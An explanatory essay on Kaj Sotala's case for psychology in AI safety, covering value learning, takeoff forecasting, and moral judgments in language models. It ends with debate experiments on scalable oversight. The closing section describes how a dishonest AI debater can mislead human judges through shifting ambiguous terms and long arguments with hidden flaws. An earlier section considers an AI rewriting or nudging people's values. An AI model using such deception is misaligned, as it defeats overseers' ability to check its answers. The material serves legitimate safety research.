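# Kaj Sotala's case for cognitive science and psychology in AI safety

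## What Sotala argued in 2017

AI safety is research aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. In *Cognitive Science/Psychology As a Neglected Approach to AI Safety*, Kaj Sotala argued that the field was overlooking psychology and cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychology, neuroscience, computer science, linguistics and philosophy. He posted the essay on 5 June 2017 on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. He was responding to the career advice of the time, because every guide he had seen directed newcomers to mathematics and computer science. His example was the AI safety syllabus of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. Its reading list was built around computer science, and it advised that "Ideally your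 undergraduate degree would be mathematics and computer science". Sotala thought there were obvious good reasons for recommending those two subjects, but he objected that the guides rarely even mentioned the study of the mind.

Much of AI safety concerns alignment, which means making an AI system act in line with people's intentions and values. Nobody can yet specify what people value precisely enough to program it. One proposed solution is value learning, in which engineers build an AI that learns what people value and acts on it, instead of giving it a fixed list of values. Both the AI and its designers must form some idea of what goes on in human minds.

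Sotala lists a 2015 master's thesis in computer science in *Academic Papers*, so he was not simply promoting his own discipline when he argued for cognitive science and psychology. He did research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and for what became the Center on Long-Term Risk. In *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, Kumar (2016) records a recommended grant of $20,000 from the Future of Life Institute for a project on whether AI systems can learn concepts, including moral ones, the way humans do. According to his own profile, Sotala now makes his living as an emotion coach and Substack writer.

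The essay's case rests on four lines of research: building a culture of safety among AI researchers, forecasting how fast AI could surpass people, defining human values, and keeping an AI's goal tied to the right things as its understanding of the world changes.

### A safety culture among AI researchers

Besides the technical problem, Sotala raised the social problem of getting the AI research community to take safety concerns seriously. A method for building safe AI does little good if the people who build AI ignore it. He cited one work on why people misjudge dangers and another on what might motivate researchers to act.

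Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) drew on experiments about systematic errors in human judgment. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that psychologists call availability. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, subjects thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study compared such errors with the coverage of deaths in two newspapers and found correlations of .85 and .89. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so availability would lead people to underrate the risk of one. Yudkowsky's closest comparison is to people living on flood plains, who refuse even heavily subsidised insurance and treat the floods they have lived through as the worst that can come.

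People also overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will. If seven independent safeguards each have a 90% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Yudkowsky pointed out that extinction risk resembles the second example, because any one of several disasters would be enough, and that a reassurance of the form "there is no need to worry, because of A, B, C, D and E" can fail if a single item fails.

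The same research also gives reason to doubt some warnings. Adding detail to a story can make it feel more probable, even though the detail can only make it less probable. Business students about to travel to Thailand would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but other students in the same programme would pay only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip. This error could make a vivid account of an AI seizing power seem more probable than it is, just as it does with reassurances.

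Knowing about a bias may not cure it. Yudkowsky described an experiment on hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome predictable once it has happened. Of the subjects who knew only what a city had known before a flood, 76% thought precautions unnecessary. Of those who also knew that the flood had come, 57% called the city negligent, as did 56% of a third group who were explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias. This limits what psychology can offer AI safety, because a safety culture needs ways to correct biases and much of this literature only describes them. AI researchers plausibly make the same mistakes about AI, but that is an inference, since the subjects in these studies were judging floods, deaths and flights.

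The other work is about motivation. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Seth Baum (2017) observed that the AI field concentrates on making systems more capable, and treated the promotion of beneficial designs as a problem in the social psychology of AI researchers. Baum distinguished extrinsic measures, which are constraints and incentives meant to influence even researchers who have no wish to build beneficial AI, from intrinsic measures, which try to make researchers want to build it. A funder can attach conditions to a grant without knowing much about how the recipients think. Changing what they want is harder, and a social psychologist would have most to offer there.

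### From human expertise to AI takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The length matters because it limits what anyone could do in response.

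Sotala turned to psychology here because an account of how expertise arises has to start with humans, the only general intelligence available for study. He cited a paper of his own and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which uses evidence from human evolution and differences in human intelligence.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala responded to writers who argue that prediction is limited. In their view, small measurement errors grow as a forecast reaches further ahead, and each extension can require exponentially more data and computing, so past some point extra intelligence helps little. Sotala accepted that limits exist and asked whether humans are anywhere near them.

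Sotala began with an account of human expertise drawn from the psychologists Gary Klein and Anders Ericsson. On this account, experts have built up mental representations that they use to judge which cues matter, what should happen next and what to do. Klein described a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was strangely quiet, and hotter than a small fire should have made it. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor then collapsed. The fire was in a basement he hadn't known was there. His hunch came from a mismatch between the scene and his mental representation of an ordinary kitchen fire.

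Representations like his improve only with practice and feedback. Weather forecasters repeat the same task and soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts often never learn the answers to their questions, which may never recur, and long experience does not make them much better than novices.

Machine learning systems also improve by finding the features of their data that predict an outcome. Sotala therefore assumed that a very capable AI's abilities would depend at least partly on models that resemble an expert's representations. He could then ask which of human experts' limits a machine might escape.

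In unfamiliar situations, experts imagine how events might unfold. Klein found that these mental simulations tend to stop at around three causal factors and six steps, probably because working memory holds no more. Sotala argued that an AI with a larger working memory could track more factors and pursue several lines of inquiry at once. To illustrate the possible benefits of better simulation, Sotala used the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its organisers scored forecasts on the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible and a constant answer of 50% earns 0.5. After the first year, the best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster would get 0.25 by always giving about 65% to the answer that turned out true, and 0.37 by always giving about 57%. The superforecasters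 were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were at 100 days.

Sotala also considered learning speed. People differ widely in how much they learn from the same experience, and higher ability seems to keep helping even near the top of the human range. Sotala cited a long-running American study of exceptionally talented young people, comparing the top and bottom quarters of a group already drawn from the top 1%. In the top quarter 32% earned doctorates, compared with 20% in the bottom quarter and about 1% of the general population. The size of the birth canal and the energy a brain consumes limit human intelligence for reasons unrelated to how useful more of it would be. Sotala reasoned that it would be a coincidence if returns began to diminish exactly where human biology stops. An AI also would not always have to wait for slow feedback from the world. Chess players learn a lot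 by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then looking it up, and an AI could do something similar with recorded games, proofs or conversations.

All this is much stronger evidence that AI could surpass human experts than of how soon it could do so. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues against Bostrom that even if the whole human range of intelligence is narrow, it does not follow that AI development will cross it in days or weeks. The same objection applies here, because differences between people show that better minds are possible but not how long engineers, or an AI improving itself, would need to build one.

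Sotala nevertheless says in the essay that it remains plausible for AI systems to become major actors within days or weeks. That wording comes from an early draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala 2016), where he based the claim on the fact that nobody had established a minimum time for the transition, apart from trivial physical limits. But not knowing the minimum leaves decades as open a possibility as days. Sotala dropped the phrase when he revised the manuscript for the journal *Physica Scripta*. He wrote only that development could be very fast under certain conditions, for example if going beyond the human level took larger simulations and more parallel attention but no genuinely new ideas.

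The forecasting evidence is also weaker than it looks. Sotala suggested that adding a few more variables to a simulation might greatly improve foresight, because superforecasters could predict much further ahead than other people and probably did not weigh vastly more factors. But he had no count of the factors either group considered. The superforecasters could have been better at judging the same few factors, in which case their success is little evidence of what a bigger simulation would achieve. He also conceded that human working memory can't be enlarged by adding chips, as computer memory can. It may depend on how well a brain separates relevant information from irrelevant, and improving that would take research of unknown difficulty.

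Most concretely, the paper suggested that AI might first become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and programming, which need little contact with the outside world. That suggestion has held up well. By 2026, AI systems were proving new theorems and writing much of the software at the leading AI companies. AI took years to reach that point, which leaves open how fast it would advance from there.

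### Values, diamonds and changing pictures of the world

Sotala wrote that defining human values is one of AI safety's central problems. His boldest claim was that only research centred on psychology could make sense of it. Psychology and neuroscience would explain how people come to value things, and he hoped this would lead to a definition precise enough to build into an AI. He cited Luke Muehlhauser's *A Crash Course in the Neuroscience of Human Motivation* and his own *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), a first attempt at such a definition, and called both very preliminary. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that defining values is a question for philosophy.

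Even a good definition can stop matching an AI's model of the world when the AI learns something new. MIRI had listed this difficulty among its technical problems as "multi-level world-models", and Sotala explained it with the example of an AI built to make diamonds. At first the AI's model contains diamonds as basic objects, and its goal is to increase their number. Then the AI learns physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no separate entry for diamonds. The goal still refers to the entry in the old model, so the AI has to work out which arrangements of particles that entry stood for.

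A chemist would define a diamond as a lattice of carbon atoms, each with six protons and bonded to four neighbours. The AI would have to find that translation itself. If it found none, it might conclude that the number of diamonds is zero whatever it does, and its goal would no longer guide it. If it settled on a wrong translation, such as anything that sparkles in the right way, it would fill the world with glass. Researchers use the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding what an AI's goal refers to after its picture of the world has changed. Diamonds are an easy case because chemistry defines them exactly, whereas no science offers an exact definition of friendship or fairness.

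Sotala had seen no paper that tackled the problem directly and proposed starting from how people handle it. A jeweller who takes up chemistry, for example, still keeps track of her stock. One possible explanation comes from the philosopher Steven Horst, who argues in *Cognitive Pluralism* that people keep many models of the world and never merge them into a single picture. These models range from the basic expectations about objects that psychologists call core knowledge to full scientific theories. They contradict one another, and people switch between them to suit the situation. On this view, the jeweller uses her everyday model in the shop and her chemical model in the laboratory, so she can count her diamonds without first translating "diamond" into particle physics.

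An AI might likewise keep the model in which its goal made sense and learn when to use it. That does not yet solve the diamond problem, because an AI that makes diamonds by moving atoms needs both models at once and has to be able to recognise that a particular lattice in one is a particular stone in the other. Horst argues that people have many models and leaves it to cognitive scientists to find out how they switch between them. In an earlier article, *World-models as tools*, Sotala had suggested that the brain learns which model to use partly through reinforcement learning (learning from reward) in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. He admitted that this explains little, since reinforcement learning there seems to play some part in all human thought and behaviour.

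People may also be an imperfect example to copy. A commenter under the essay remarked that many people had independently compared an AI's disorientation after such a change to existential angst in humans. If the comparison is sound, people sometimes fail at this task, and a system modelled on them could fail in the same way.

### Three uses and a recommendation

Sotala drew three general uses for the study of the mind from these examples. It can guide attempts to influence how people behave, as with a safety culture. It may also reveal properties that other general intelligences would share, since humans are the only general intelligence anyone has been able to examine. This is the hope behind the work on takeoff. Finally, it may help designers decide how an AI should think in order to align it with human values, which is the purpose of the research on values and world-models. Only this last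 use bears directly on how to build an AI. In the discussion under the essay, Sotala agreed that work on safety culture and takeoff was not technical safety research, but insisted that work on values and world-models was.

Sotala recommended that anyone who wants to make an impact in AI safety have at least basic proficiency in mathematics and computer science, and that some people in the field have cognitive science or psychology as their main background, or at least a minor in it. He thought no single book could replace such a degree, but he named a few introductions to cognitive psychology, including one he had not read. He admitted that he knew of no good introductory textbook on social psychology, which Baum's approach to safety culture depends on. The essay gives examples of useful work but no estimate of how many such people AI safety needed, or how much they would add compared with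 the same number of extra computer scientists.

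## A psychological definition of human values

Before Sotala claimed that only research centred on psychology could make sense of human values, he had tried out a definition of them in a workshop paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016). He began by rejecting preference, the usual formal stand-in for a person's values.

### What preferences leave out

In economics and decision theory, a preference is a ranking of options. If a person's rankings are consistent, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that they can be represented by a utility function, which gives each option a number. Economists infer the rankings from people's choices and leave out the reasons behind them. This lets economists predict behaviour without a theory of the mind, but Sotala thought it made preference a poor definition of value. He considered the missing reasons a worse problem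 than the one critics usually raise, which is that people's choices are too inconsistent to fit any utility function.

One difficulty is inner conflict. In a psychological task called Less Is More, a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and receives the treats on the tray she does not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five and so get two, even though they understand the rule. Anyone who inferred preferences from these choices would conclude that the children prefer fewer treats. Sotala presumed that they don't prefer fewer, though the researchers had not reported how the children felt about losing. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary for general readers, used the example of a student with conflicting preferences about studying for an exam. An economist can treat the three-year-olds' choices as mistakes, which don't reveal preferences, but telling a mistake from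 a preference requires knowing something about children besides their choices.

Choices also don't show the difference between wanting and liking. Sotala cited the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who distinguished the two as separate brain processes. Liking is close to how good a food tastes, and wanting is close to craving. An intervention can suppress one without suppressing the other. A person with a compulsion may keep choosing something she no longer enjoys.

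A ranking also doesn't explain how values change or how they extend to new situations. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". After the invention of the aeroplane, this rule would have made every flight trespass on the land below. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala's explanation was that landowners lost very little from the change and it made air travel possible. Recognising this requires knowing why people care about owning land. The fact that landowners object to intruders would, on its own, be a reason to forbid the flights. Sotala had written in an earlier blog post, *Desiderata for a model of human values*, that any model of values should be able to find such compromises.

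### From reward to value

Sotala's own account starts with evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave more surviving relatives, but no animal can observe how its actions affect that number. It can notice hunger, pain and sweetness, so evolution should favour animals that find rewarding whatever tended to help their ancestors reproduce. In a simulation by Satinder Singh and colleagues, agents could do nothing immediately useful for the first half of their lives. The most successful reward function made them enjoy practising simple skills that they would need in the second half. Sotala took this as a reason why people might enjoy play for its own sake.

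Reward is immediate, but an animal also has to judge situations that only lead to reward later. In reinforcement learning, the value function does this by estimating the future reward to expect from a situation. Sotala described it in words. For the simple case in which each situation leads to one known successor, the textbook formula is

V(s) = r(s) + γV(s′)

Here r(s) is the immediate reward of situation s, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that drinking a coffee is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. The café brings no reward itself but leads to the coffee, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The street leading to the café is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

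An animal can't learn the value of every situation separately, so it needs concepts that group situations with similar prospects. A café, a kiosk and an office coffee machine look different, but a person can quickly get coffee at any of them. Sotala found some support for this idea in an AI that DeepMind had trained to play Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, its internal representations of two screens tended to be close together when the screens had similar value, even if they looked different.

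He therefore defines human values as concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person comes to value for their own sake. The brain stores their value at least partly as affect, the positive or negative feeling attached to them. For example, people's feelings about nuclear power predicted their support for it independently of their general worldview. Affect also spreads backwards from its source, as one would expect of a value function. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest going there. This evidence fits the hypothesis, but it also fits other theories that allow feelings to follow expectations.

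If the café closes, a learner that knows the structure of the example predicts that the street will lose its appeal but the coffee won't. If there is a second café one step further on, the street is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 9 = 7.29, so the person should still walk that way, slightly less keenly. A learner that has only a record of the person's choices sees a hundred mornings on the same street and has no reason to expect a different choice the next morning.

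This prediction doesn't require deep psychology, however. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer rewards from behaviour, could also infer that the person wanted coffee. Sotala compared his account with a proposal of this kind by Eren Sezener, in which the AI searches all possible programs for those that explain a person's actions and favours the simplest. Sotala doubted that simplicity would narrow the search enough. A psychologist can narrow it further by identifying which rewards people are likely to have.

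Psychology matters more when the person still loves the street after the café closes. Sotala distinguished instrumental values, which lose their appeal when the original reward disappears, from intrinsic values, which keep it. The formula can represent an intrinsic value only if the street has gained its own reward. If that reward is 2, the street is worth 10.1 before the café closes and 2 afterwards. Sotala drew the distinction in a diagram but gave no rule for predicting which values would survive. An AI that guessed wrong could preserve habits people no longer value or remove things they had come to love.

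### A machine that learns values

Sotala's proposed value learner would first map what a particular person finds rewarding, including food, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map the person's concepts and the affect attached to them, and use these to rank possible outcomes. For an unfamiliar scenario, it would estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it, and use that to predict how they would come to value it.

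People's values conflict, so the learner would also have to predict how someone resolves a conflict. Sotala borrowed a model from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions and that people turn to reasoning when their intuitions clash. In Haidt's example, a person may feel that abortion is wrong when she thinks about the fetus and right when she thinks about the woman. She goes back and forth until one side feels right. An AI could simulate this process and might consider more of the relevant intuitions than she would.

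An AI that ranks outcomes by future reward could take the shortcut of rewriting people's brains so that everything feels rewarding. To prevent this, Sotala proposed judging the AI's own actions by the person's existing values and ruling out any rewriting that conflicts with those values. He would still have let the AI nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, if their existing values allowed it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cautions that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so a measure of how well an AI satisfies those preferences can't distinguish respecting people from shaping what they want. Sotala's test would catch a sudden rewriting more easily than a long series of nudges, because each nudge changes the values used to judge the next one.

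The paper acknowledges that its framework was not specific enough to yield any novel predictions. It also acknowledges that, although the framework could represent a drug addict's wish to quit as negative affect around being a drug user, it did not fully explain why the addict takes the drug anyway. That gap is awkward, because one of Sotala's main complaints about preference concerned inner conflict.

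He also admitted that basing the definition on liking rather than wanting was only a conjecture. One of his own examples seems to favor wanting. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but rats deprived of salt start to want it before they have tasted it while deprived. A value function is a prediction, and the wanting in this experiment came early enough that it could have been a prediction. Liking may still be the better guide to what an AI should give people, but that is a judgment about what matters, which the experiment can't settle.

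### The dispute over what is good

The reader who called the definition of values a question for philosophy was thinking of what people ought to value, and argued that people's beliefs are weak evidence of what is good. An AI built to follow popular belief might serve a racist majority.

The reader cited "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience", in which the philosopher Selim Berker criticised the psychologist Joshua Greene. Most people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene used brain scans to argue that the intuition against pushing deserves less trust. Berker answered that the argument depends on which differences between the two cases matter morally, which a brain scan can't show. Another commenter defended Greene, arguing that if both sides agree to distrust judgments from an unreliable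 mental process, then evidence about the process counts. But the two sides would first have to agree on what makes a process unreliable in moral matters, which is also a philosophical question.

Sotala accepted Berker's criticism of Greene and offered a separate argument. Philosophers have never managed to define even "man" by a set of rules without counterexamples, yet people use the concept without trouble. Their brains seem to build complicated statistical models from examples, much as neural networks learn to recognise objects. If moral concepts work the same way, the search for explicit principles of goodness will fail, and an AI will need a model of how human brains make moral judgments. Sotala was willing to treat "good" as what people would agree on after long examination, and saw no other way to test a moral claim.

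The objector replied that this argument would prove too much. Physicists also propose hypotheses, criticize them and accept those that survive, but nobody concludes that physicists should study psychology. Sotala agreed that physics works by consensus among people who have studied the subject. That concession doesn't help him, because those people reach agreement by examining arguments and experiments, and studying them would teach a psychologist little about the physical world.

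In reply to another commenter, who didn't believe in moral truth at all, Sotala made the narrower claim that psychology would still be needed to work out what a single person values, which has to come before working out what everyone values. The objection doesn't defeat this claim, which concerns what people do value and leaves open what they should. The argument from concepts also holds as a reason to learn values from examples instead of writing them down as rules. But it doesn't show that the learner needs a psychological theory, since the neural networks in Sotala's own comparison had learned to recognise objects without one.

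### Newer accounts of preference and agreement

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) has since made the critique of preference much more detailed. It examines the common assumption that people choose roughly what they prefer, with some random error. In the usual form of this assumption, the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the utility the person expects from it. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she chooses the best option more reliably. Random error can't explain why most of a group of three-year-olds point at the wrong tray, because any positive β makes the better choice the more likely one.

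We cannot rule out from behaviour alone that people try to frustrate their own preferences and usually succeed, a problem Zhi-Xuan and colleagues took from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. An AI that learns from choices therefore needs some assumption about how people fail to act on their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested resource rationality, the idea from cognitive science that people make sensible use of limited time and thinking power. This is good support for Sotala's narrower position, at least for an AI that can learn only from behaviour.

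Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticised reward functions, and their criticism applies to Sotala's account. A standard reward depends on the present situation, but whether someone has kept a promise depends on what she said last week. A reward function also gives each option a single number, which makes every pair of options comparable. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security under a dictatorship may think neither is better and still not consider them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed modelling such a decision in three steps. The person evaluates each option separately for political freedom and for security, tries to weigh these evaluations against each other, and then acts on the resulting ranking, which may leave some options unranked against each other. Like Sotala, they treat preferences as the product of something deeper, but they keep the person's different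 values separate for longer.

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) considered what an AI should do when people's values differ. Contractualism is the view that people should act on the agreements they would reach under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement in full is rarely practical. Levine and colleagues argued that people approximate it with methods that take less effort, such as following a rule, imagining what would happen if everyone did the same, or simulating a negotiation, and that an AI could use these methods too.

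They measured the benefit of an arrangement by multiplying together what each person gains from it. If two people gain 4 each, the product is 16. If one gains 7 and the other 1, the total gain is the same but the product is 7, so the more even split scores higher. The AI should choose the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the cost of using the method.

Levine and colleagues gave four language models 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when its owner is out of reach. In the easy cases, following the rule gave the right answer. In the hard ones, breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person it protects. Models that reasoned from rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most text. When the prompt told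 models to choose a method first, they kept most of that accuracy and wrote less. The researchers had marked the contractualist answer as correct, so the results show that models can apply the method, but not whether its answers are morally right. Because Levine and colleagues defend contractualism on philosophical grounds and use psychology to find less demanding ways to approximate it, their work avoids the objection to Sotala's essay.

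### What language models learn without a theory

Charlie Steiner, commenting on *Desiderata for a model of human values*, suggested that an AI could learn the structure of human values on its own, and that people would then have to specify which parts of its world model represented those values. Language models, which learn mostly by predicting human text, now provide a test of this idea.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked people and models to rate sentences about acts such as donating a kidney to a stranger or selling counterfeit cancer medicine. For the models they reported in detail, moral ratings correlated with human ratings at between .91 and .99, where 1 is a perfect match. The models did this without being given a psychological definition of value, which counts heavily against the "only" in Sotala's claim, at least for clear cases.

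In the same models, morality could distort judgments of other kinds of value. People's grammar ratings were almost unrelated to how moral a sentence was. But Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, rated the grammar of a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, and rated one about paying for clean water at 9.29. When Cho and colleagues disrupted the model's internal representation of morality, its judgments of grammar and price improved. Versions trained only to predict text had the same overlap between their internal representations of these values, so later training on human feedback can't be its only cause. The large commercial models did not confuse morality with grammar, so better training may remove this weakness.

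Other gaps may be harder to close. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that the models matched human judgments only where people largely agreed. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of Americans on 116 short moral scenarios. Most models put more weight on care and fairness than the Americans did, and less on authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each company's larger, more capable models were further from the Americans' answers than its smaller ones.

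Models can also make the same moral judgments as people for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested this on 500 moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all since superseded, agreed with the majority of human annotators 88% to 89% of the time. In one item, someone says that he doesn't have to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. The annotators and models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the questions about duties and excuses, the annotators most often cited keeping promises, which the models mentioned much less.

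This evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, because Machidon and colleagues drew on only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, and people also disagreed with one another about reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap on the principles behind duties averaged .265 between two people and .235 between a person and a model. It is more telling that the models leaned in the same direction, away from promises and towards harm, respect and justice. An AI that learned only from verdicts could miss this difference until it met a case where the reasons led to different answers.

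Researchers have found something like Sotala's affect-laden concepts inside a language model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) located patterns of internal activity corresponding to 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities. The more an activity activated the pattern for "blissful", the more the model tended to prefer it (a correlation of .71). Artificially strengthening that pattern raised an activity's preference score by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. The activities' scores ranged from about 600 to 2,500.

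Sofroniew and colleagues think the model learned these concepts largely from human writing, so the finding isn't evidence of how human brains store value. The parallel with affect is uncertain even for the model. Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that experiments like this one don't distinguish states that work like pleasure and displeasure from plain preferences, judgments that something is good, or role-playing.

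## Experiments on human judges and on AI models

Psychology can also contribute methods. Psychologists have long run experiments on subjects who make mistakes and cannot fully explain their own behaviour. AI safety researchers now run such experiments on the people who judge AI output and on AI models themselves. Sotala's 2017 essay did not spell out either use.

### Why the judges matter

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued for studying human judges. To teach a model human values, engineers ask people many questions about which answer or action is better and train the model on the replies, so it also learns the flaws in those replies. People judge hastily and with prejudice, they may know no medicine or law, and some questions need more thought than anyone can give them. The form of the question also matters, since people may choose better between two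 options if they have just heard an argument about them.

Ideally, engineers would train AI models on the answers people would give if they knew everything relevant, had unlimited time and had noticed their own biases. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. Nobody can observe it, so researchers look for procedures that come closer to it than a quick answer does. This is one aim of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people judge AI work that is too hard for them to check unaided.

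Irving and Askell concentrated on one such method, debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday, and one AI says Alaska and the other Bali. The AI arguing for Alaska points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The other replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. If the first AI has no better objection, Bali wins. The judge didn't need to know about the express service beforehand, because the AI arguing for Bali had a reason to mention it. Engineers would train both systems to win, in the hope that true and useful answers are the easiest to defend.

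That hope depends on the judge. Honest argument can win if she changes her mind when a debater exposes her bias, but if she prefers arguments that flatter her prejudices, the AI will learn to supply them. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, and nobody knew whether people are above it. No AI of 2019 could hold such a debate in ordinary language, so they proposed psychology experiments in which people play the debaters, with no machine learning required. They learned from an informal debate about theoretical computer science that such experiments need careful design. A layperson who had watched the whole debate picked the liar because she had misunderstood the question and the honest debater hadn't noticed.

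None of the paper's 58 references is to Sotala. He wanted to use psychology to develop a theory of what values are, while Irving and Askell mainly wanted to use it to learn which ways of questioning people produce better answers.

### How a dishonest debater can win

Irving and others at OpenAI ran experiments of this kind in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described debates over short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. They wanted judges to find the right answer within ten minutes more than 90% of the time. Their early free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

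One trick was to use an ambiguous term. A dishonest debater claimed that when the air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does rise, but that doesn't make the tub overflow, and if it includes the air, its displacement doesn't rise. The debater switched meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. Barnes and colleagues countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater made before the attack, which can't know which meaning will be convenient later.

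They found no such remedy for a later problem. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. Their example was RSA-2048, an enormous number that has prime factors nobody has found. The honest debater can prove that the factors exist. The dishonest one picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which.

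Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments of this type, without an obvious giveaway, for every physics question they had been studying, even if a judge might see through this particular example. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. An honest argument can look the same, with every checked step correct and an opponent insisting that there is a mistake somewhere. Even an attentive and unbiased judge usually couldn't tell the two apart, so better judges would not solve the problem. Psychology can reveal such a failure, but fixing it probably requires changing the rules of the debate.

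### Debate against a single adviser

Later experiments tested whether debate helps judges answer correctly. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them student debaters, who took part in 413 sessions. Judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The debaters had the text and could show the judges short quotations from it. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When humans argued, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of single-adviser sessions. When GPT-4 argued, the figures were 78% and 80%, which is no real difference.

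Judges caught GPT-4 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer, but they caught dishonest human advisers only 60% of the time. Michael and colleagues took this as a sign that debate becomes more useful as the experts become more persuasive.

They also scored the judges' confidence, with the formula

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave the right answer, and t is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who gives the right answer 90% after three extra rounds scores about −0.30, but one who gives it only 10% scores about −3.47. The average was −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. In those three conditions, the judges were right at least 74% of the time, but on average they would have scored better by saying 50% and stopping at once. They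 scored worse because they asked for too many rounds and were too confident when they were wrong.

Those judges had no prior opinion about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people do have opinions. Its 68 judges were evenly split between people who accepted the scientific consensus and people who doubted it. Across 448 debates between two copies of GPT-4o, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Across 448 sessions with a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of them kept the right answer. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 percentage points among judges who accepted the consensus. It was only 4.7 points, which could be chance, among the doubters, whose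 biases a safety researcher would most like to correct.

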